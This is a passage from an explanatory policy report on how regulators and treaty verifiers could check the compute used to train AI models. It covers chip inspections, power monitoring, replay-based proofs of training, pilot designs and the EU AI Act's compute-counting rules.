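Rival states would have to trust the same device, so Petrie and colleagues want a fully open-source design, monitored factories, and laboratories that take sample devices apart to compare them with the published plans. The devices could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a run that reaches a compute limit. Enforcement would give whoever sets the rules considerable power over other people's chips, whereas a version that only verifies claims would give states no new means of coercion.

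A less secure version could come first. It would use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a special enclosure.

### Weight snapshots and chip inspections

Shavit's system collects much less evidence from each chip and relies on random inspections. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, the firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts. An undeclared run would leave hashes that no honest, permitted training transcript could explain.

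Inspectors visit a random sample of chips or have them brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. They need to find only one chip used in a forbidden run.

For example, suppose the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that amount. Only snapshots from the second half prove a violation. If the developer spreads this half over a year, it occupies 314 chips at peak speed, or 0.314 percent of the total. Each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of having recorded a snapshot in the previous 30 days. With n inspections spread over the year, the chance of catching the run is therefore

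P = 1 − (1 − 0.00314 × 0.95)ⁿ

which reaches 90 percent at 771 inspections. The number depends heavily on the limit. For the same developer, a limit of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3, would require about 24,300 inspections a year, while a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ would require only 60.

Shavit also estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

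These calculations require a complete list of chips. Tracking new chips is practical because few factories can make advanced ones. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Chip registers and customer checks at cloud providers also identify only who controls the chips, not what runs on them.

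In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Inspectors could start by counting the chips in declared facilities and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could report their approximate location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, because the response time limits how far away a chip can be. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's private key and answer from somewhere else.

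Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, and would therefore exempt some chips from taking snapshots. This would leave another gap, because the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor.

### Reading or limiting network traffic

A tap on the network cables, like the one in the zero-knowledge blueprint, doesn't depend on the AI chip's firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, lists suitable taps as equipment that someone still has to design or find among existing products. It also recommends vetting the taps extensively and limiting what they can do, because they could leak confidential information.

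A verifier could also limit the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. The slow connection would be enough to deliver a model's answers, which are only a few bytes per token. But chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, and a full set for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Sending it at one gigabit per second would take nearly two hours.

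Inspectors could check such a limit without seeing the developer's code. However, methods for spreading training over many small sites need much less communication, so they weaken this limit and other checks that assume a large central facility.

### Compute accounting

Receipts, replay and inspections can confirm some of the work a facility did. In compute accounting, the verifier compares this work with the facility's total capacity and calculates whether a forbidden run could fit into the remaining capacity.

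Take a facility with 10,000 H100s over 90 days:

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours

If verified receipts explain 95 percent of this, 1.08 million chip-hours remain, or about 3.9 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak speed in BF16, the largest run that could fit is

3.9 × 10⁹ × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the 41 percent utilisation that Meta achieved, the figure is 1.6 × 10²⁴. A cautious verifier would use the higher number.

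| Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left | Largest hidden run at 41% utilisation | Largest hidden run at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,320,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 95% | 1,080,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 99% | 216,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 99.9% | 21,600 | 3.2 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²² |

If the chips run at peak speed, a verifier must account for 87 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The share rises to 98.7 percent for 10²⁴ FLOP and 99.87 percent for 10²³ FLOP, the proposed limit on post-training. Compute accounting is therefore much better at finding large pre-training runs than small but important additions to a model.

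The unexplained remainders also add up, because a developer can save a checkpoint and continue the run later. For example, 5 percent unexplained in each of four quarters could be enough for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier has to keep a running total over time and across all of a developer's facilities. Someone also has to confirm that supposedly idle chips were idle, which a FlexHEG device could do.

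It is harder to decide how much of a developer's computing capacity a receipt accounts for. Petrie and colleagues describe a developer showing that the FLOP of its declared workloads add up to the total capacity of its data centres. But an honest run at 41 percent utilisation leaves 59 percent of the chips' peak capacity unused. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem only if the declared work needed all the time the developer claims. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but call such a facility "a tall order".

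### What a power meter can measure

A power meter is a simpler check but an imprecise one, because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, depending mainly on the number format and the data. The same reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

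They derive a limit on the hidden work that a meter can't exclude:

hidden operations ≤ [(r₁ − r₀) × D + ΔE] ÷ r

D is the number of declared operations, and r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy that each one might have used. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except computation, and r is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might use. The chip time left over from the declared work sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies.

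Even with a perfect meter and confirmation of the declared work and its number format, the worst-case limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It may overstate what is possible, but Kimpson and colleagues showed in an experiment that a chip could hide work equal to at least 0.41 of its capacity.

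With further checks and assumptions, the limit falls to 0.059. One check re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed, which verifiers currently have no way to confirm. The lower limit also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two transformer workloads the team measured. If this limit applied to every chip in the 10,000-chip example, it would still allow a hidden run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues tested only A100s and have no version of the limit for a whole facility.

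### Recognising training by its power use

Electrical measurements are more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. Chips report their own power use, temperature and clock speed, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could use it to invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a later NVIDIA chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

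The detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of a step, when memory speed limits the chip and it draws less power. The probe took ten million readings a second, but using only one reading in 256 barely affected the result.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so it may work less well against a new disguise.

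Installing a probe on every GPU would be a large job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one meter for a whole facility could be enough. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power. Their software follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed only two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

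With 288 such windows in a day, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms daily. The team therefore combined the results of many windows, which reduced the rate to about 0.1 percent for a whole day. Against the most effective disguise they tried, this method still caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In a separate experiment with a small language model, the same disguise required 93 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

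The main weakness is that the power data came from a simulated data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but had to construct the inference part and did not check it against real recordings. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, could also trigger the detector.

### Checking declared work against a reference recording

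*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test that needs no examples of forbidden work. Software builds a statistical model from a reference recording of the current that a GPU draws during permitted work, and a monitor raises an alarm when the current no longer fits the model.

Kimpson used a coil to record 23.4 hours of GPU current while the GPU was idle, training or running inference. Only training counted as prohibited. A model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

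One alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. But if the rate were one alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. A regulator would need a further test to decide which alarms to investigate.

The method depends above all on a trustworthy reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of declared idle time. A verifier would notice this error at once and could correct it. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, because the software then treats training as normal. The monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm during declared work.

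The verifier therefore has to know what the GPU did during the recording, and the current alone can't establish that. Replay, attestation or direct supervision of a known workload might. These methods would be needed only during the recording, and the sensor could take over afterward. A new model or new software would probably require a new recording.

Kimpson's experiment also treated all training as prohibited. A frontier developer's data centre normally does a lot of permitted training, and distinguishing one training run from another may be much harder than distinguishing training from inference. For now, the results apply best to facilities that promise to do no training.

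### How close the hardware is to use

Ansari's April 2026 study rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The table compares some of these ratings with estimates from designers and other researchers.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Possible immediately if inspectors have access (Scher and Thiergart) |
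| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Promising in simulation but untested at a real facility (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Trusted execution environments for checking AI workloads | Requires R&D | Basic versions for model evaluations likely soon, but perhaps not secure against states (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Deployable proof of concept by mid-2029 (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
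| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Several years for very high security (Petrie and colleagues); less than two years to design and test one version for existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) |

Ansari defines "requires R&D" as technically plausible but without a working prototype. That label is too pessimistic for replay, because Gensyn's Open-1B run demonstrated it on a small model. Ansari's discussion of proof of training covers the original proof-of-learning method and Shavit's proposal, but none of the later replay systems.

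The rating for power monitoring included a warning that no published study had measured how often it misclassifies other work as training. The studies from later in 2026 give the first such figures, though only from single GPUs and simulations.

The estimates for FlexHEG are harder to reconcile. Scher and Thiergart made theirs in November 2024, and 17 months later Ansari still described the design as at an early stage. They estimated how long a development project would take, so their figure could still hold if nobody had started one. Their figure was also for a version that a data centre could add to existing chips. For mechanisms inside new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

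Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of these mechanisms are not ready, but argue that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors can use existing tools to count chips and check connections, although they can't watch every facility continuously.

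## What an outside party needs before it can run a pilot

In most published experiments with these methods, one research team trained the model, designed the check and ran it. A pilot is the lowest of three levels of adoption and would bring in someone with a different interest in the result.

| Degree | What the outside party does | What this demands |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Checks an agreed training run to learn how well the method works | A willing developer, a contract, and a run that has not started yet |
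| Accepted evidence | States in advance that a passed check will count towards an obligation that developers can also meet in other ways | Measured error rates, independent attempts to defeat the method, and a specification that a second verifier could follow |
| Requirement | Makes the check compulsory for every developer a rule covers | Legal powers, coverage of every kind of model in scope, enough machines and verifiers, appeals and penalties |

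A method can be ready for a pilot but unsuitable as a regulatory requirement. For instance, a regulator could still learn a great deal from piloting a method that handles only dense models. But a rule based on that method would exempt many frontier models and give developers a reason to choose an exempt design.

### Records from the first step

A pilot has to begin before training does. Once training is over, a developer can still hash the final weights and any checkpoints it kept, but it can recover states it didn't save only by repeating the training with software that gives repeatable results. Hashes published after the run also don't show whether the developer altered the record first.

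A checkpoint that allows replay takes up much more space than the weights alone. In Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues stored each weight in two bytes and the optimiser's two running averages in four bytes each, for a total of ten bytes per weight. At that rate, a resumable checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 4 terabytes, five times as much as the weights. To replay a whole run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also have the developer commit to the schedules for checkpoints and random seeds.

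The verifier also needs an executable description of the run, including rules that rarely apply. The Open-1B software skipped five weight updates whenever the gradient exceeded a set size, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. An auditor without this rule would calculate ten updates that the developer never made and wrongly flag ten steps in an honest run.

Gaps in the description can also help a provider cheat. When Xia and colleagues left the starting model's identity out of their record, a provider could swap in another model undetected, and when they left out the link to each batch, it could use undeclared data. Developers also change their plans during long runs, as Meta did with Llama's data mixture, so the format needs to allow dated amendments that the developer commits to before the training steps they cover.

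### A place to replay that both sides trust

A developer may not want to put its weights on a government's machines, and a verifier has little reason to trust a replay run on the developer's own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists, among the things that still have to be built, small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a larger version, a "mutually verified data center" for confidential computations. They think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre AI but could within a few years with a serious effort.

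The site needs suitable hardware as well as guards. If exact replay needs matching chips, a verifier would have to buy each new generation that developers use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds an air gap, memory wiping, and repeated calculations on several different trusted machines, so that one compromised machine cannot determine the result.

Both sides must also trust the checking software. An earlier version of Xia and colleagues' verifier accepted two forged records in a 20-step test, and the corrected version rejected them. Open-1B relies on a proprietary arithmetic library from Gensyn, so an auditor who uses the library to repeat a step would also repeat any error in it. An auditor should be able to read such code or compare it with an independent version.

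A first pilot can avoid much of this difficulty by using a small model trained on public data, with no trade secrets. The two sides could then rent machines from a cloud provider that neither controls, and add confidentiality protections in a second round.

A trusted execution environment might be enough for that second round. The H100's single-chip protection is too limited for replaying a frontier model. But at ten bytes per weight, the full training state of a 2-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes, so a replay should fit on one 80-gigabyte H100. The verifier would see the result and a signed hash of the program that produced it, but not the weights.

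### Models the current methods don't cover

The zero-knowledge blueprint doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites. Replay could in principle handle all three, but each requires more information in the record.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different set of weights when the router scores two sets almost equally. The results may then differ by much more than rounding error, so a check that tolerates only small differences could fail an honest developer. Exact replay avoids this problem if the routing calculation is also repeatable.

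For reinforcement learning, the developer has to record which version of the weights produced each attempt, because large systems often generate attempts with slightly older weights than the ones they are training. The developer also has to save the original responses from any tools the model used during training, since the same web search, for example, may give different results a month later. The replay then shows that the model's training followed from those responses, but not that they were genuine.

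When a model is trained at several sites, the verifier needs a record for each site and one for each time the sites combine their results. A verifier at one site could find every local step correct and still miss an undeclared contribution from elsewhere. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many small data centres will lose little efficiency. In that case, checking a few large facilities would not be enough.

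### Hardware faults and false claims

Training with 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 694 million GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU. At the blueprint's rate of undetected chip errors, such a run would have roughly 7,000 to 70,000 errors. If the run had a million steps and each error corrupted a different step, between 0.7 and 7 percent of the steps would fail an exact replay even if the developer had reported the run honestly.

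An auditor who re-ran 100 of those steps would have at least a 50 percent chance of finding a mismatch, and a 99.9 percent chance at the higher fault rate. Rejecting the run over a single mismatch would therefore be unfair. But a rule that tolerated mismatches in 7 percent of steps would let a dishonest developer do what it liked in 70,000 steps.

A verifier can repeat a failed step on other machines to rule out a fault in its own equipment. If the error is in the original record, repeating the step won't show whether a faulty chip or a dishonest engineer caused it, because either can produce the same wrong number.

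A developer could produce better evidence during training by repeating random steps and logging any mismatch before learning which steps the verifier would choose. The Open-1B team did something similar after interruptions, when it restarted from an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals, but this covered only the steps it happened to repeat. The pattern of errors may also help, since chip faults should not favour particular data or push the weights consistently in one direction. A verifier would need tested thresholds before drawing conclusions from that pattern.

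Natural faults probably won't occur in a small pilot, so one team could insert both random bit errors and deliberate false steps, and another team could try to tell them apart.

### Terms to settle before training starts

The parties first need an exact claim, such as "these weights result from 40,000 steps of this specification on this dataset, starting from this seed". They then need to know how likely the test is to miss a violation of a stated size and how likely it is to fail an honest developer. A false-alarm rate like that of Kimpson's power monitor might be acceptable in a small pilot but not across a large facility.

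In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the verification hardware company Lucid Computing sets a target in advance, which is to estimate compute from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. That would be accurate enough to expose a large understatement of compute, but not to confirm that a run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP was below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A verifier also needs legal authority or a contract, and a contract is enough for a pilot. Opportunities for a pilot may come soon. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California has passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. An auditor's contract would have to explicitly mention training records,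 because an auditor can test a finished model without them.

The developer can keep the checkpoints and data that serve as evidence, while the verifier keeps signed hashes of them. The hashes are useless to a thief, but the verifier can use them to detect any later change to the evidence. The contract must specify how long the developer has to keep the material.

Neither side should be able to influence which parts the verifier examines. Xia and colleagues' full design selects them using the first number that a public randomness service issues after the verifier has acknowledged the sealed record, although their prototype generated its own random numbers. The developer must be limited to one sealed record, because otherwise it could prepare several, wait for the number, and submit whichever looked best on the sampled parts.

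Confidentiality terms should list what may leave the secure site, perhaps only the number of segments checked, the number that failed and the software version. Interest in such arrangements extends beyond training. In May, two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop on producing evidence about AI systems, including for confidential outside evaluations. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended.

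A training pilot could copy the terms of Lucid Computing's testbed. A government-funded research institute hosts the equipment and attacks it. The institute writes its own test plan without the company reviewing it in advance, and the two sides agreed to publish the results, favourable or not. Agreeing on publication beforehand matters because a company whose product has failed has a strong reason to call the details confidential.

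A pilot needs a procedure for resolving disputes, with a set order of steps and a deadline for each. The verifier could first repeat the failed segment on a second machine, then let the developer repeat it under observation, and finally send the first disputed calculation to a neutral laboratory. A developer might also refuse to hand over a checkpoint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, so the verifier would not have to prove what the missing material contained.

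The last term sets the consequence of a failed check. Xia and colleagues note that financial deterrence works only if someone can enforce the penalty, and they did not test such an arrangement. A pilot could use a mild consequence, such as replaying the whole run and publishing the outcome. Heavy fines would discourage volunteers and would be hard to justify while nobody knows how often honest developers would fail the check.

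### An illustrative pilot

Consider a pilot with a model of 2 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real project. Training takes

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, this takes 333 GPU-hours, or just under two days on a server with eight GPUs. Re-running 1 percent takes about 3.3 GPU-hours.

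That figure depends on efficient software. The deterministic methods that Xia and colleagues tested on a 7-billion-parameter model would raise it to between 3.8 and 5 hours. At Open-1B's 5 percent utilisation, it would be about 27 hours.

How much the 3.3 hours can reveal depends on how often the developer saves its state. Suppose each step uses a million tokens, so there are 40,000 steps, and the developer falsifies one unbroken block of 400. The verifier re-runs whole segments, chosen at random, until it has covered 1 percent of the run:

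| State saved every | Storage | Segments re-run | Chance of catching the false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 8 TB | 4 of 400 | 4% |
| 10 steps | 80 TB | 40 of 4,000 | 33% |
| 1 step | 800 TB | 400 of 40,000 | 98% |

The computation is the same in every row, but many short segments are much more likely to hit the block than a few long ones. A contract that promised only to "check 1 percent of training" would therefore leave the chance of detection largely unspecified.

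With the cheapest storage option, the verifier would need to re-run 273 of the 400 segments for a 99 percent chance of catching the block. At this scale, it might as well re-run everything. The blueprint's cost estimates imply about $2 per GPU-hour, so a complete replay would cost less than $700. The pilot could use that replay as a reference for correct results, plant violations of different sizes in copies of the record, and measure how often sampling finds them.

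The honest segments would provide limited evidence about false alarms. If all 400 matched, the verifier could say with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate was below about 0.75 percent per segment. Catching falsification of 1 percent of a long run takes 459 checks, and at a false alarm rate of 0.75 percent, an honest developer would have a 97 percent chance of failing at least one of them. A regulator would need to see thousands of honest segments match, on varied hardware, before it could treat one failed check as serious evidence of falsification.

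### The same check at frontier scale

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 26 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's training run. The table assumes the same speed and price as above, a million steps, and a developer that falsifies 0.1 percent of them.

| Share re-run | GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs | Cost | Chance of selecting a false step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 million | 289 days | $14 million | over 99.9% |
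| 0.1% | 690,000 | 29 days | $1.4 million | 63% |
| 0.01% | 69,000 | 3 days | $140,000 | 10% |

The 1 percent check would use 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the EU's threshold for a whole training run. It would cost little compared with the run itself, which would cost $1.4 billion at the same price. A regulator would find it harder to get secure use of 1,000 suitable chips for most of a year than to pay for the check. A 0.01 percent check is much easier to arrange, but it would usually fail to catch this developer.

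These estimates also assume that the developer can supply the full state before any selected step. Xia and colleagues' trial had a checkpoint only every five steps, so the auditor had to re-run 34 steps to examine eight. At that ratio, the smallest check in the table would take nearly 300,000 GPU-hours. The verifier's own chips would also make 70 to 700 errors during a 1 percent replay at the blueprint's fault rate.

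Sensors would be a separate expense. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on traffic within a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the facility's total cost. For a $10 billion facility, this is $20 million to $150 million, which is more than the cost of the largest replay in the table, although the taps could be used for many runs.

### Pilots so far

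As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published pilot in which an outside party checked how a developer trained a model, though companies or governments may have run private ones.

Lucid Computing's testbed comes closest in how it is organised, because an outside institute controls the attacks. It uses 16 H100s alongside the institute's ordinary work, and the project is due to last 18 months. But its first three claims concern where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. A positive result would provide no evidence of how that model was trained. The company has not yet published results, and it says the design is not ready for a treaty and cannot detect work on chips without its equipment.

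Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that re-runs workloads, with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo lists training on agreed code and data among the claims such tools might check, and asks companies and governments which claims they need most. Lucid Computing cites an Amodo progress review that rates the security of replay servers as not on track and reports that adversarial testing of replay has not begun. Both companies develop these technologies and would benefit from more investment, but the rating is unfavorable to their own field.

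Two research projects invite outsiders to take part. Anyone can download Open-1B's records and repeat a training step, although Donaghy and colleagues report no results from outside auditors. Liu and Sharma opened a public leaderboard where other developers can submit certified training runs. Those submissions would be a useful test, but a leaderboard for research models lacks most of the terms a regulator would need, including a way to settle disputes and a penalty for cheating.

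Anthropic, a frontier developer, has also built a prototype proof system, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It proves that a response came from a particular committed model. This could help an evaluator confirm that customers receive the model it tested, but the proof starts from finished weights, so it doesn't show how the model was trained.

Many researchers want to begin with inference, by proving that chips only run permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach and accepts that training is probably harder to check. But Lui warns against putting most resources into the easier problem, because verified training would allow some development to continue under an agreement, whereas inference-only checks suit a complete pause. Lifland (2026), in *Verified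 Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes starting instead with regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on how much compute a company devotes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. An auditor could test such a report without replaying a whole training run, but would still need a reliable way to classify the work.

Starting with inference makes sense technically, since a verifier can check one answer without reconstructing months of earlier steps. But putting off training pilots until the inference tools are finished would be risky. A verifier can check inference on an existing model, but a training pilot needs a new run with records from its first step. If a developer starts its next large run without keeping those records, the verifier will have to wait for the one after that.

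## What regulators ask for and whether they use proofs

A regulator that wants to know how much compute went into a model currently asks the developer. As of early December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws modelled on California's appear to mention, accept in advance or require a proof of training. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers to document their training compute and allows the European Commission to demand further information.

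### What the EU AI Act requires

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several parts of the Act from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under Article 51 of the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class on other grounds.

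Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. In practice, that means a compute estimate and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

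This duty applies only to developers above the threshold, who have little reason to exaggerate their compute. A developer that considers itself below the threshold sends no notice, even though it is harder to prove that all the computation behind the weights stayed below a limit.

Article 53 applies to developers whether or not their models pose systemic risk. They must keep technical documentation and provide it on request. Annex XI lists the contents, including the number of operations, the training time, the energy used, and how the developer obtained and selected its data. Developers that publish their weights and architecture under an open-source licence are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-weight developer that understated its compute could therefore avoid the notice, the extra safety duties and the documentation.

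Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions checkpoints, training transcripts or replay.

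### How the Commission counts compute

A proof of a compute total is useful only if both sides agree on what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) resolve many questions about what to count. In an annex, the Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues recommended a narrower definition in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covering only computation that contributes directly to weight updates.

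The difference matters most for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the guidelines count the computation for all 100. Suppose the model being trained also wrote the samples, has N parameters, and each sample is L tokens long. The total is

100 × 2NL + 10 × 6NL = 260NL

but the usual formula, 6ND, gives only 60NL when D covers just the tokens used for training. A proof that covered only the weight updates would therefore account for less than a quarter of the legal total. Reinforcement learning raises the same issue.

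The guidelines exclude several kinds of computation:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something;
- training a parent model used in distillation, or a separate model used to score answers.

In the earlier example, an 8-billion-parameter student is trained on a trillion tokens from Llama 3.1 405B. Under these rules, the developer counts the computation used to train the student and generate the text, about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in all, but not the computation used to train the teacher. If the text is publicly accessible, only the student's training counts, which is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. A verifier would need to know whether the text was public as well as how much computation took place.

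The exclusions also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's total. A cloud provider may know that a developer used ten million chip-hours, but it can't easily tell how many went to research experiments that the developer is allowed to leave out.

Developers can choose their own estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the error is within 30 percent, only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ ensures that the true total is under the threshold.

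An example in the guidelines shows how much a compute estimate can depend on one assumption. For one image model, the Commission knew only that training took 200,000 hours on a particular chip. It assumed 50 percent utilisation and estimated about 10²³ FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, which is also common, the estimate would have been 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

### How a regulator could check a reported figure

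Erben and colleagues also examined how the Commission could verify what developers report. The easiest method is to compare the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, perhaps with a third based on energy use. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a moderate lie may go unnoticed.

Consider a developer that uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reports 0.9 × 10²⁵. The true figure is 1.67 times the reported one, so a regulator that somehow made a perfect estimate of its own would still see a gap within the normal range. The developer could also make its two estimates agree. Assume that it trained a 405-billion-parameter model on H100s at 41 percent utilisation:

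| Input | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10.3 million | 10.3 million |
| Utilisation | 41% | 24.6% |
| Training tokens | 6.2 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| Total by either method | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The chip-hours are true, so the cloud provider's bill would support the report. The false utilisation figure is believable because Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range. The report breaks the 30 percent rule, but the regulator would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

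A working proof of training could expose this lie. According to the formula in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' zero-knowledge blueprint, ten random checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of catching it if someone had built the system and installed its network taps before training began.

**Cloud-provider records.** Cloud companies already track their customers' chip use for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues think the companies could identify many large training runs from the number of connected chips and how long they were used. These records would come from someone other than the developer, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a run. In the example above, the limit at the chips' peak speed is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with both the true report and the false one.

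A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies, or own its data centre. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help. The study found it unclear whether the AI Act authorises the Commission to obtain such records, and suggested that developers could voluntarily request them as evidence.

**Customer identification and chip registers.** A government could look for undeclared training runs by requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. It could also map large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales or satellite images. These measures would show which companies could have trained a large model, but not whether they did.

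**Inference from performance.** Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a regulator could investigate a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This takes few resources and requires no access to secrets, but it can detect only large discrepancies. Under a 2020 scaling law that the study cites, a model's loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Using 1.67 times as much compute would lower the loss by only about 2.5 percent, which a developer could also achieve with better data. Post-training further weakens the link between compute and performance.

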